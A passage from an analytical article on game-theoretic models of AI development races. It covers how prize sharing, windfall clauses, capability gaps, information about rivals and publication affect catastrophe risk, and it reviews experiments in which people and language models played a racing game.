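Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If all the labs move at the same speed, nobody's chance of winning changes, so the contest no longer gives them a reason to hurry. The labs also count the whole hazard. The only remaining reason to hurry is the 0.25 percent for discounting, so the labs keep slowing down until another month of delay would save no more than that.

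| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, half κ | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, double κ | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Doubling κ and adding a fourth lab give the same result because in both cases the labs put everything that isn't reserved for safety into capability research, which is the most the model allows.

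Labs could cut research almost to nothing and still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. He also assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months. Safety research continues in the meantime, and each extra year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

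Even if the common rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the best rule would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

The contest affects labs only through the product of κ and π. If κ stays the same and the winner's prize falls from 3 units to 1, π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent, the same as when κ is halved. If the prize grows to 9 units instead, the probability rises to 81 percent. So a valuable prize is less dangerous when speed does little to win it, for example because customers can easily switch to a better system released later. Publishing all capability findings immediately would remove the contest, since no lab could get ahead.

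### What Gan's results depend on

The catastrophe probabilities in this model aren't forecasts. Gan borrows some inputs from the AI Futures Project and assumes others himself, including the size of the prize.

He doesn't measure κ either. He assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and then picks the κ that makes this their best choice. At that speed a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percent, so he assigns the rest to the contest. A lab might also race because it underestimates the danger or because its investors want revenue soon, and he would be counting those motives as part of the contest.

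The underestimate could be important. If the true risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would make the labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a prize. He cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed race, so they may understate its risk. Still, a lab whose leaders believed these estimates might not slow down much if the prize disappeared.

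The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Racing labs run a 75 percent risk, and labs under the common rule run about 6 percent, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

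The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance of winning. The 91 percent figure therefore applies to a policy that removes only the contest, as perfect prize sharing would. It is not the share of the extra danger that the contest causes.

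Prize sharing would do less if AI were safer to begin with. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, which the common rule lowers to about 4 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of this smaller gap if done first, but only 20 percent if done second.

The common rule isn't necessarily the best one for the public, either. It balances the labs' own profits against their own losses, so it leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe and what the public would gain from having better AI sooner.

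### Sharing the prize

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate much of their profits if those profits become extremely large. According to *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom first proposed the idea and the Centre for the Governance of AI developed it. Firms might agree early on because few expect profits that large and the promise costs them little today.

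*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. How much this helps depends on what the firms think of the causes that receive the money. The paper measures this with donation enmity, written here as *d*. At *d* = 0 a firm values the donations as much as winning the money itself, and at *d* = 1 it thinks they are as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

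$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

Two firms with μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no information run a 50 percent risk of catastrophe if they pledge none of the prize. If they pledge half of it to causes they value fully, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls to zero. If they value pledged money at only 60 percent of money they keep (*d* = 0.4), the same pledge leaves a 20 percent risk, and they would have to pledge 62.5 percent of the prize to remove it.

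With a 62.5 percent pledge and *d* = 0.4, the clause raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.56. The winner gives away most of its profits but no longer risks having none. In this race, firms would gain even by pledging the entire prize, as long as they thought the donations were less than three-quarters as bad as a disaster.

The paper finds that firms have more reason to make the pledge when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from safety. Each firm might still prefer to let the others make it. The suggested solution is a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm that refuses can't benefit from the others' pledges, because its refusal cancels them.

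The choice of who receives the money could undo the benefit. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the winning company's management would probably choose the causes. A chief executive might go from personally controlling a few percent of the profits to directing half of them, including to political causes. Chief executives of the losing companies, who may own some of the winner's shares through investment funds, would get less from those shares.

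In the model's terms, the losers would dislike the donations about as much as they disliked the winner. A chief executive who dreaded a rival's politics would have more reason to race than before. A reader replied that the original proposals would pay the money into a trust outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that the criticism was about how firms would probably carry out the idea, and that they knew of no firm that had set up a binding trust. The post suggests that firms agree in advance on the same beneficiaries, so that it would matter less who won.

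Tan also recommends sharing the prize, but his model demands much more of it. To close the suicide region, the follower's share has to be at least

$$f^* = \frac{(1-p)D}{I + 2(1-p)D}$$

In the earlier example, the required share is 100/210, or about 48 percent. A 25 percent share would hardly help. The leader would expect −50 and the follower −80, so both would still want to go first. If the catastrophe gets worse, the required share rises towards half.

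In the 2013 model, two teams with μ = 1 need much less sharing than the players in Tan's model. If the winner gets two-thirds of the prize and the loser gets a third, enmity is 0.5 and the race adds no danger. Teams in the 2013 model already have a reason to be careful, so sharing only has to reduce the temptation to be careless. In Tan's model nothing else holds a player back, so sharing has to remove almost all of the advantage of going first.

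Tan's alternative is to make it more expensive to win unsafely. A developer would have to put down a deposit, and would lose it if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would face this loss, so it doesn't cancel. To close the suicide region when the winner takes everything, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. In the example that is 1,000, ten times what the AI is worth. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. He thinks smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments, and that the full rule could work for disasters that people survive.

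### Would the winner pay?

A promise to share the prize makes a race safer only if the other developers expect the winner to honor it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who is ahead, because most would still prefer it to no agreement. This is reassuring about the period before anyone has won. But once a firm has built a safe AI, the promise can no longer make the race safer, and the firm would be better off keeping the money unless it values the donations as much as its own profits.

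A pledge to share the prize reduces the risk less if the firms doubt that the winner will pay. The two firms in the earlier example removed a 50 percent risk by pledging half the prize to causes they fully valued. If each thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the winner will pay, the loser can expect a fifth of the prize instead of half. Effective enmity is then 0.8, and the firms run a 37.5 percent risk.

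Ordinary contract law might not remove these doubts. A firm close to success could sell its technology to a company that had never signed. A court would then have to decide what the broken promise was worth before any profits existed, and it might well find the profits too speculative to award much. The paper acknowledges that the winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

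That last problem is worst when the prize is largest. A well-drafted agreement could bind a company that wins a commercial contest like the one in Gan's model, because the company still has to obey courts and governments, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both. Tan describes the windfall clause as a treaty between rivals, but in his model the leader dominates the follower in every domain, including militarily, so the follower would have no way to collect its 48 percent. If the follower expected that, it would treat its share as zero and try to deploy first.

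## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's margin doesn't affect the danger when no team knows any team's capability. It matters a great deal when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader can then work out how careful it can be and still win, given how far behind the second team is and how much that team minds losing.

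### How much safety a lead buys

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so the second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level and Δ is the capability gap. If the leader has 0.3 more capability and chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team must choose a level below 0.5.

Overtaking gives the second team an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team gets 1 − *e* when it does. The second team therefore stops competing when

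$$s - \Delta = (1-e)s$$

which gives

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. At any higher level of safety, the second team would gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues take this as the leader's safety in equilibrium.

At *e* = 1, the second team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would overtake the leader if it could do so at any safety level above zero. The leader therefore has to stay ahead even of a rival that drops every precaution, which limits its safety level to the size of its lead. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50 percent risk.

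| Capability gap (Δ) | Disaster risk at *e* = 1 | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a race with a clear leader is much safer than a close one. The second team never wins, but when it is close behind, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. A tiny head start also decides a patent race with ε-preemption, but there it makes the rival quit at once.

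The figures in the right-hand column are slightly optimistic. A team that is going to lose anyway gives up nothing by being more reckless than it needs to be, and the leader then has to speed up to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety could end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2 at *e* = 0.5, though there is no such range at *e* = 1.

The model also shows why a larger field is dangerous when capabilities are public. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams are a third of a point apart on average and the average disaster risk is 67 percent. With five teams the average gap is a sixth of a point and the risk is 83 percent. (Whether the teams would be safer not knowing the gap is a separate question.)

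### A laggard that can still win

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Their preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, both states see both levels and decide at the same time whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can choose any version its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

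The risk of disaster depends on how close the deployed version is to the most capable one the state can build. Full implementation means deploying the most capable version, which carries the higher risk. Partial implementation means deploying a version one level lower, which the state understands better. A state at level 2 can therefore use a level 1 version more safely than a state at level 1 can. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

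Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss decides who goes first if the versions are equal. If both attempts achieve nothing, the race continues. A state gets 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster. These are the 2013 model's payoffs minus 1, except that *e* must be below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

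Suppose a state at level 1 expects the leader to win safely next period. The state has time for one attempt, with a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and the attempt is worth −0.1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.46, so the state makes the attempt. At an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and the attempt −0.22, so it waits.

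The laggard's capability matters as well as its enmity. If the attempt had only a 5 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would value it at −0.61 and wait. The released abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same pattern. A laggard that is fairly capable and highly adversarial cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weak or only moderately adversarial laggard holds back until it has caught up.

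Catching up can make a desperate state safer. Once it knows more, it can deploy the same AI system it would have gambled on before, but at lower risk because the system is no longer at the limit of its knowledge.

In one of the paper's examples, full implementation has an 11 percent risk of disaster, partial implementation has a 1 percent risk, and each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up. If enmity is 0.95 and an attempt with a level 1 version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, through either victory or disaster, then a laggard at level 1 faces an 11 percent chance of disaster and only a 3 percent chance of victory. It makes the attempt anyway, because losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster. With these numbers, the model gives a total disaster risk of about 41 percent while the laggard is behind and 7 percent if it catches up.

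That large difference arises only when enmity is extreme. In this example, the laggard gambles only if enmity is above roughly 0.75. At an enmity of 0.5 it waits, and the total risk is about 7 percent whether or not it has caught up.

A close race can also be more dangerous in this model. In another of the paper's examples, partial implementation has a 5 percent risk, states learn faster and enmity is 0.3. If full implementation has a 25 percent risk, neither state deploys while one is behind. The leader can wait because it will probably reach level 3 first. If the laggard catches up, the former leader can no longer count on this. Both states deploy partially, and the total risk rises from about 4 to 9 percent.

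A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has an extra reason to hurry, since winning quickly would prevent the laggard's attempt. This incentive resembles the saviour premium in Tan's model, except that here the leader is right to think its own version is safer, because it knows more about the technology.

Stafford and colleagues also modeled a race among three states. When enmity or the laggards' capability is low, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards. When both are high, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

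### Why the two models disagree

The models differ most in what a team gains by cutting safety when it is level with a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score always wins. Suppose two level teams with *e* = 1 both choose a safety of 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.25. If one cuts its safety to 0.49, it is certain to win and its expected payoff rises to 0.49. Its rival then has the same reason to undercut it, and this continues until safety reaches zero.

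Stafford and colleagues' race is much less decisive. In the example with an enmity of 0.95, a tied state that switched from partial to full implementation would get the first try. But its chance of winning on that try would rise only from 13 to 14 percent, while its chance of causing a disaster would rise from 1 to 11 percent. Tied states stay careful because they gain so little by switching. If full implementation worked much better, they would use it, and the close race would be dangerous too.

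The two models also differ in how far the leader can shut out its rival. In the 2013 model, a leader that gives up enough safety can be sure of winning, so only its own AI can cause a disaster. In the later model, the leader's attempt may achieve nothing, and the laggard then gets its turn, so no lead is secure until one state reaches level 3.

Stafford and colleagues consider their assumptions about how the race ends crucial. In their model, a state's chance of completing the technology doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is. If the race instead ended when the laggard gave up, they think both sides would probably cut the most corners just before the laggard reached the point of quitting, because a little extra speed would matter most then.

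Both models imply that a competitor too far behind to win is harmless. Their results differ for one that is behind but could still win by taking a large risk. Knowing that one AI laboratory was, say, six months behind another therefore wouldn't be enough to determine how dangerous their race was. One would also need to know whether the second laboratory could win by skipping precautions, and whether its leaders regarded defeat as nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

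The 2013 model probably exaggerates the danger of an exact tie. Developers can't be sure that a slightly faster project will finish first, or that the first system will give its owner the expected advantage, so they gain less from a small cut in safety. But the model is useful for a contest in which a small lead is decisive. Stafford and colleagues' model seems a better guide when a powerful system might not deliver what its developer expects.

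The disagreement affects policy. Suppose one of two hostile powers leads in some autonomous weapon and the other is ready to gamble. Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. In the 2013 model, helping the laggard would increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues think it may be better than either to build trust between the rivals or dissuade both from deploying. Lower enmity never increases the danger in either model.

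### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

The other main result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people act more boldly once an activity becomes safer.

A state that would never use an AI system with a 25 percent risk of disaster might use it if the risk fell to 15 percent. If the state was previously using a safer system, or none at all, this safety improvement has made a disaster more likely. Its rival may then feel pressure to use a riskier system as well.

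Stafford and colleagues show this in a race that starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. The risk from partial implementation stays at 5 percent, and only the risk from full implementation changes. They assume that the states find the safest equilibrium, so the real danger could be higher.

With an enmity of 0.3, the states' behaviour depends on the risk of full implementation. If the risk is above about 20 percent, both states wait while one is behind, and use only partial implementation if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader uses partial implementation and the laggard waits, but both switch to full implementation if they draw level. Below about 17 percent, both use full implementation from the start.

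With an enmity of 0.6, the states are bolder and already use full implementation at all the risks shown here. The total disaster risks, worked out from the paper's values, are:

| Risk of full implementation | Total disaster risk at *e* = 0.3 | Total disaster risk at *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Every improvement helps the more hostile states, but for the less hostile ones, reducing the risk of full implementation from 25 to 15 percent quadruples the total risk. Further improvements to full implementation alone can't bring the total back down to its original 4 percent in this example, because the model doesn't allow full implementation to be safer than partial implementation, which has a 5 percent risk.

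Safety research helps the more hostile pair of states and harms the less hostile pair. The more hostile states were already taking the risk, so they could not become less cautious in response.

In Gan's model, where labs can adjust their speed by small amounts, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states must choose among a few separate versions of the technology, so a slight improvement in safety can lead them to choose a much more dangerous version. This second result is therefore most relevant to a technology that states are holding back because it is a little too risky.

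Stafford and colleagues' own example is the fully autonomous weapon. They say that major military powers have avoided fielding such weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings until the improvement is large. Researchers could also make a less powerful version safer, which would give states a reason to choose it over the more dangerous one. In the example above, that would mean reducing the 5 percent risk of partial implementation.

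Those suggestions depend on knowing whether states are holding back and how close they are to changing their minds. An outside researcher would rarely know either. If the researcher withheld a finding because they wrongly assumed that rivals were holding back, the rivals would go on using a technology that the finding could have made safer.

### How people play the race

Two experiments from 2026 tested behaviour in a race game, one with people and one with language models. In both, each player's risk affected only that player, so neither tested how players respond to a shared disaster.

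For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each pair raced for a prize of 100 units, worth £2. An unsafe round moved a company half a step further than a safe one. The winner's chance of a setback was the share of its rounds played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players could see both companies' progress and each other's previous choices.

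The game gives players a reason to take risks when the race is close. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe round out of nine is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that one round carries only a 10 percent risk, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 from a tie. But if both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

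From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time with both the 60 percent and the 90 percent maximum. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely with the 90 percent maximum. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the earlier results, people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. Each person's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played the race.

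The main findings came from exploratory analysis after those predictions had failed, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. The clearest finding is that players copied their opponents' unsafe choices. For players with an average lead, the odds of making an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher when only the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round than when both players had been safe.

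The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just been unsafe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. An analysis that assumed position had the same effect after every kind of round found no clear effect.

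The experiment therefore gives limited support to Stafford and colleagues' account of the frustrated laggard. Its rules also give a laggard less to lose by gambling than their model does. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one that takes risks and still loses keeps its earnings from each round. However, their main results still held in a version of the model with private risk, where a leader doesn't need to stop a reckless laggard to protect itself.

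### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares the 340 people's records of play with 60 records from each of seven language models playing the same two-company game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22 percent of choices, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano in 54 percent.

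Similar averages could come from different behaviour. Play varied widely between people, while most of the language models repeated a few patterns. The best predictor of the next choice was the opponent's last choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, and the distance between the two companies for GPT-5-nano.

In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, leaders chose it more often than those in last place, 63 percent to 50 percent. The researchers point out that unsafe rounds move a company forward faster, so the companies in the lead may be the ones that were already playing recklessly. The same problem makes it hard to tell from any record of a race whether a developer's position caused its behaviour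 or the other way round. When the prompt gave no description of the executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option 84 to 87 percent of the time, whatever its position.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When the researchers tested a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a new move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. A language model that makes such mistakes could take a risk without working out whether it is behind or what it could lose.

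The prompt affected unsafe play more than position in the race did. In the language models tested this way, changing the executive's description from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

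## Does knowing more about rivals make the race safer?

In one version of the 2013 model no team knows any team's capability, and in another every team knows them all. Most real developers have a fair idea of their own capability but have to guess at their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also solved this intermediate case, which they call private information.

### Teams that know only their own capability

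A team that knows its capability, *x*, can base its safety level on it. In equilibrium all the teams follow the same rule, *s*(*x*), and a more capable team always gets a higher score. The most capable team therefore wins. A team with capability *x* wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, and the chance of that is

$$\left(\frac{x}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it overtakes any rival that was only slightly more capable. How much this helps depends on how tightly the scores are bunched. Let *s*′ be the extra safety a team chooses for each extra unit of capability. A unit of capability then adds only 1 − *s*′ to a team's score, so raising the score by ε has the same effect as adding ε/(1 − *s*′) to capability. Each extra win is worth *se*, as before, and the cut gains the team

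$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{(n-1)x^{n-2}}{(1-s')\mu^{n-1}} \cdot se$$

The cost is again ε times the team's original chance of winning. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives (*n* − 1)*es* = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

$$s = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

or full safety if *x* is larger than *en* − *e* + 1.

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so weaker winners are more dangerous. A team with a capability of 0.2 would run a 90 percent risk of disaster if it won, and a team with a capability of 1 would run a 50 percent risk. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by making its AI less safe, and stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead.

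The rule no longer includes μ, the importance of capability, but μ still affects the danger because it determines how often the winner is weak. When μ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.5, the same level every team chooses when none knows anything. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its average safety is one-third and the disaster risk is 67 percent.

### When extra teams lower the risk

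Adding teams makes each team less careful at any given capability, since *en* − *e* + 1 grows with *n*. But the winner is the best of a larger field, so it is less likely to have low capability. When μ is high enough, the second effect is larger.

Suppose μ is 10 and *e* is 1. With two teams, any team with a capability of at least 2 chooses full safety, so there is danger only if both fall below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. With five teams, the cutoff rises to 5, but all five fall below it only about 3 percent of the time, and the most capable team is then usually not far below it. The disaster risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

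This is a weak argument for having more developers. At *e* = 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.3, and the risk is then below 2.5 percent for both. When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who split up existing teams would also need to make sure the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

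### Three levels of knowledge

The 2013 formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. This holds in their model when the comparison is with total ignorance, which is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but not for every additional piece of information. In the last row, teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn their rival's.

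Whether learning about the rival makes the race safer depends partly on μ. With private information, a bad outcome requires both teams to be weak, whereas with public information it requires only that they be close in strength, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. At μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

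When μ is low, every possible winner is weak, and knowing the capability gap between teams can make the race safer. In the last row, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 0.27. A leader that knows it is 0.2 ahead can choose 0.4, because at an enmity of 0.5 the second team isn't willing to cut its own safety enough to overtake it.

Total ignorance is hardly an option for a developer that has already built several AI systems and seen how they perform. The practical choice is usually between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and μ are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that rivals would need for an agreement. (Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back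 together.)

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

All these figures assume that the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. They keep the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs of the 2013 model, but a state with score *k*₁ now beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability

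$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}$$

where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 65 percent chance of winning, and if *m* is 20 it gives 88 percent. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into the 2013 model. Gan's contest has the same form, with arrival dates in place of scores. (Polborn's *m* is on a different scale, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

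Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. They also find that public information, where states can see each other's capabilities, is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6.

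When capabilities become public, states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. When the gap is wide, the laggard sees that skimping on safety won't win it the race, and the leader sees that it can be careful and still win.

Decisiveness has most effect on the states that are close. Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. A cut of ε in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4, which is worth *se* times that, and costs it ε/2. The two balance at

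$$s = \frac{2}{em}$$

or full safety if this is above 1. At *e* = 1, level states choose a safety of 0.1 when *m* is 20, 0.4 when *m* is 5 and 1 when *m* is 2. So the most dangerous situation under public information quickly becomes safer as the race becomes less decisive.

The improvement is slower under private information. The winner and the loser are usually some distance apart, so a little more luck hardly changes either one's chances at first, and neither has much reason to change its behaviour. A state that knows it is weak therefore keeps cutting corners on safety. It also wins more often than it would in a decisive race, and when it wins, its low safety level determines the risk of catastrophe.

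High decisiveness doesn't guarantee that public information is worse, though. If the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases at μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9. With a lower μ, private information is again the riskier of the two. At an enmity of 0.5, public information becomes riskier only when μ is above about 1.67. (The condition printed in the article has a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square, and would put this threshold at about 2.4.)

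The 73 percent in the table above assumes that the second team is no more reckless than it needs to be. If that team took no precautions at all, the figure would be 87 percent, and public information would be worse than private information in that row too. The model with luck resolves this ambiguity. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that their version has only one equilibrium under public information, which approaches the less reckless case as *m* grows, because a trailing team with even a slight chance of winning has a reason to keep some precautions.

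In all these comparisons, only the winner's safety affects the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's choices contribute, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both become less careful. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally, the two uninformed teams in the table's first row would choose a safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and their risk would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

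Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude in a draft of the article that openness about capabilities should help in the early stages of research or in a new field, because a given lead is then a weak predictor of who will win. In the final stages, secrecy may be safer. This policy would be difficult to follow because nobody is likely to know when the final stage has begun, and developers can't easily hide their progress from rivals that have followed it for years.

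The model also takes the level of information as given, but real developers choose what to reveal and try to find out what others are hiding. A developer with a long lead has a reason to prove it, since this might persuade rivals to give up. Rivals may then take a developer's silence as a sign that its lead is short, and race accordingly.

### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past races, one for each combination of a large or small gap and private or public capabilities.

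The missile gap is their example of a large gap with private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building up its arsenal. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

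The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The model's claim that the United States took risks because it thought it was weak therefore can't explain the whole build-up.

Sputnik is an example of a small gap with public information. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme little urgency. The Soviet launch showed everyone how close the race was. The United States sped up, failed with a launch in December and put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking a race. Its secrecy may have helped, and so may its neighbours' limited capacity, since few of them could have built a bomb.

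The atomic bomb is meant to show the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much surer that effort would produce a bomb. Secrecy and spending increased, and the project later went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942. That made losing to Germany worse, and would have made the race more dangerous even if decisiveness had stayed the same.

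The same history gives mixed evidence on whether better information about a rival makes a race safer. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg's history of nuclear planning, note in their draft that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

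These examples show how the model could apply to real races, but they don't test it. There is only one example for each combination, and the examples differ in enmity, budgets and politics as well as in information. Also, the danger in the missile race was mainly an arms build-up, whereas the model is about accidents with a new technology.

### Publishing the technology

Sharing technology changes the race differently from revealing how capable a rival is, because it lets a developer copy what the rival has built.

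Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When labs share a frontier, a lab that brings its own finish forward by a month brings everyone's forward too, so it faces all of the extra hazard. Each lab therefore weighs speed against danger exactly as it would under the common rule. In Gan's baseline, ideal publication lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 6 percent, half the risk that remains when only the contest is removed.

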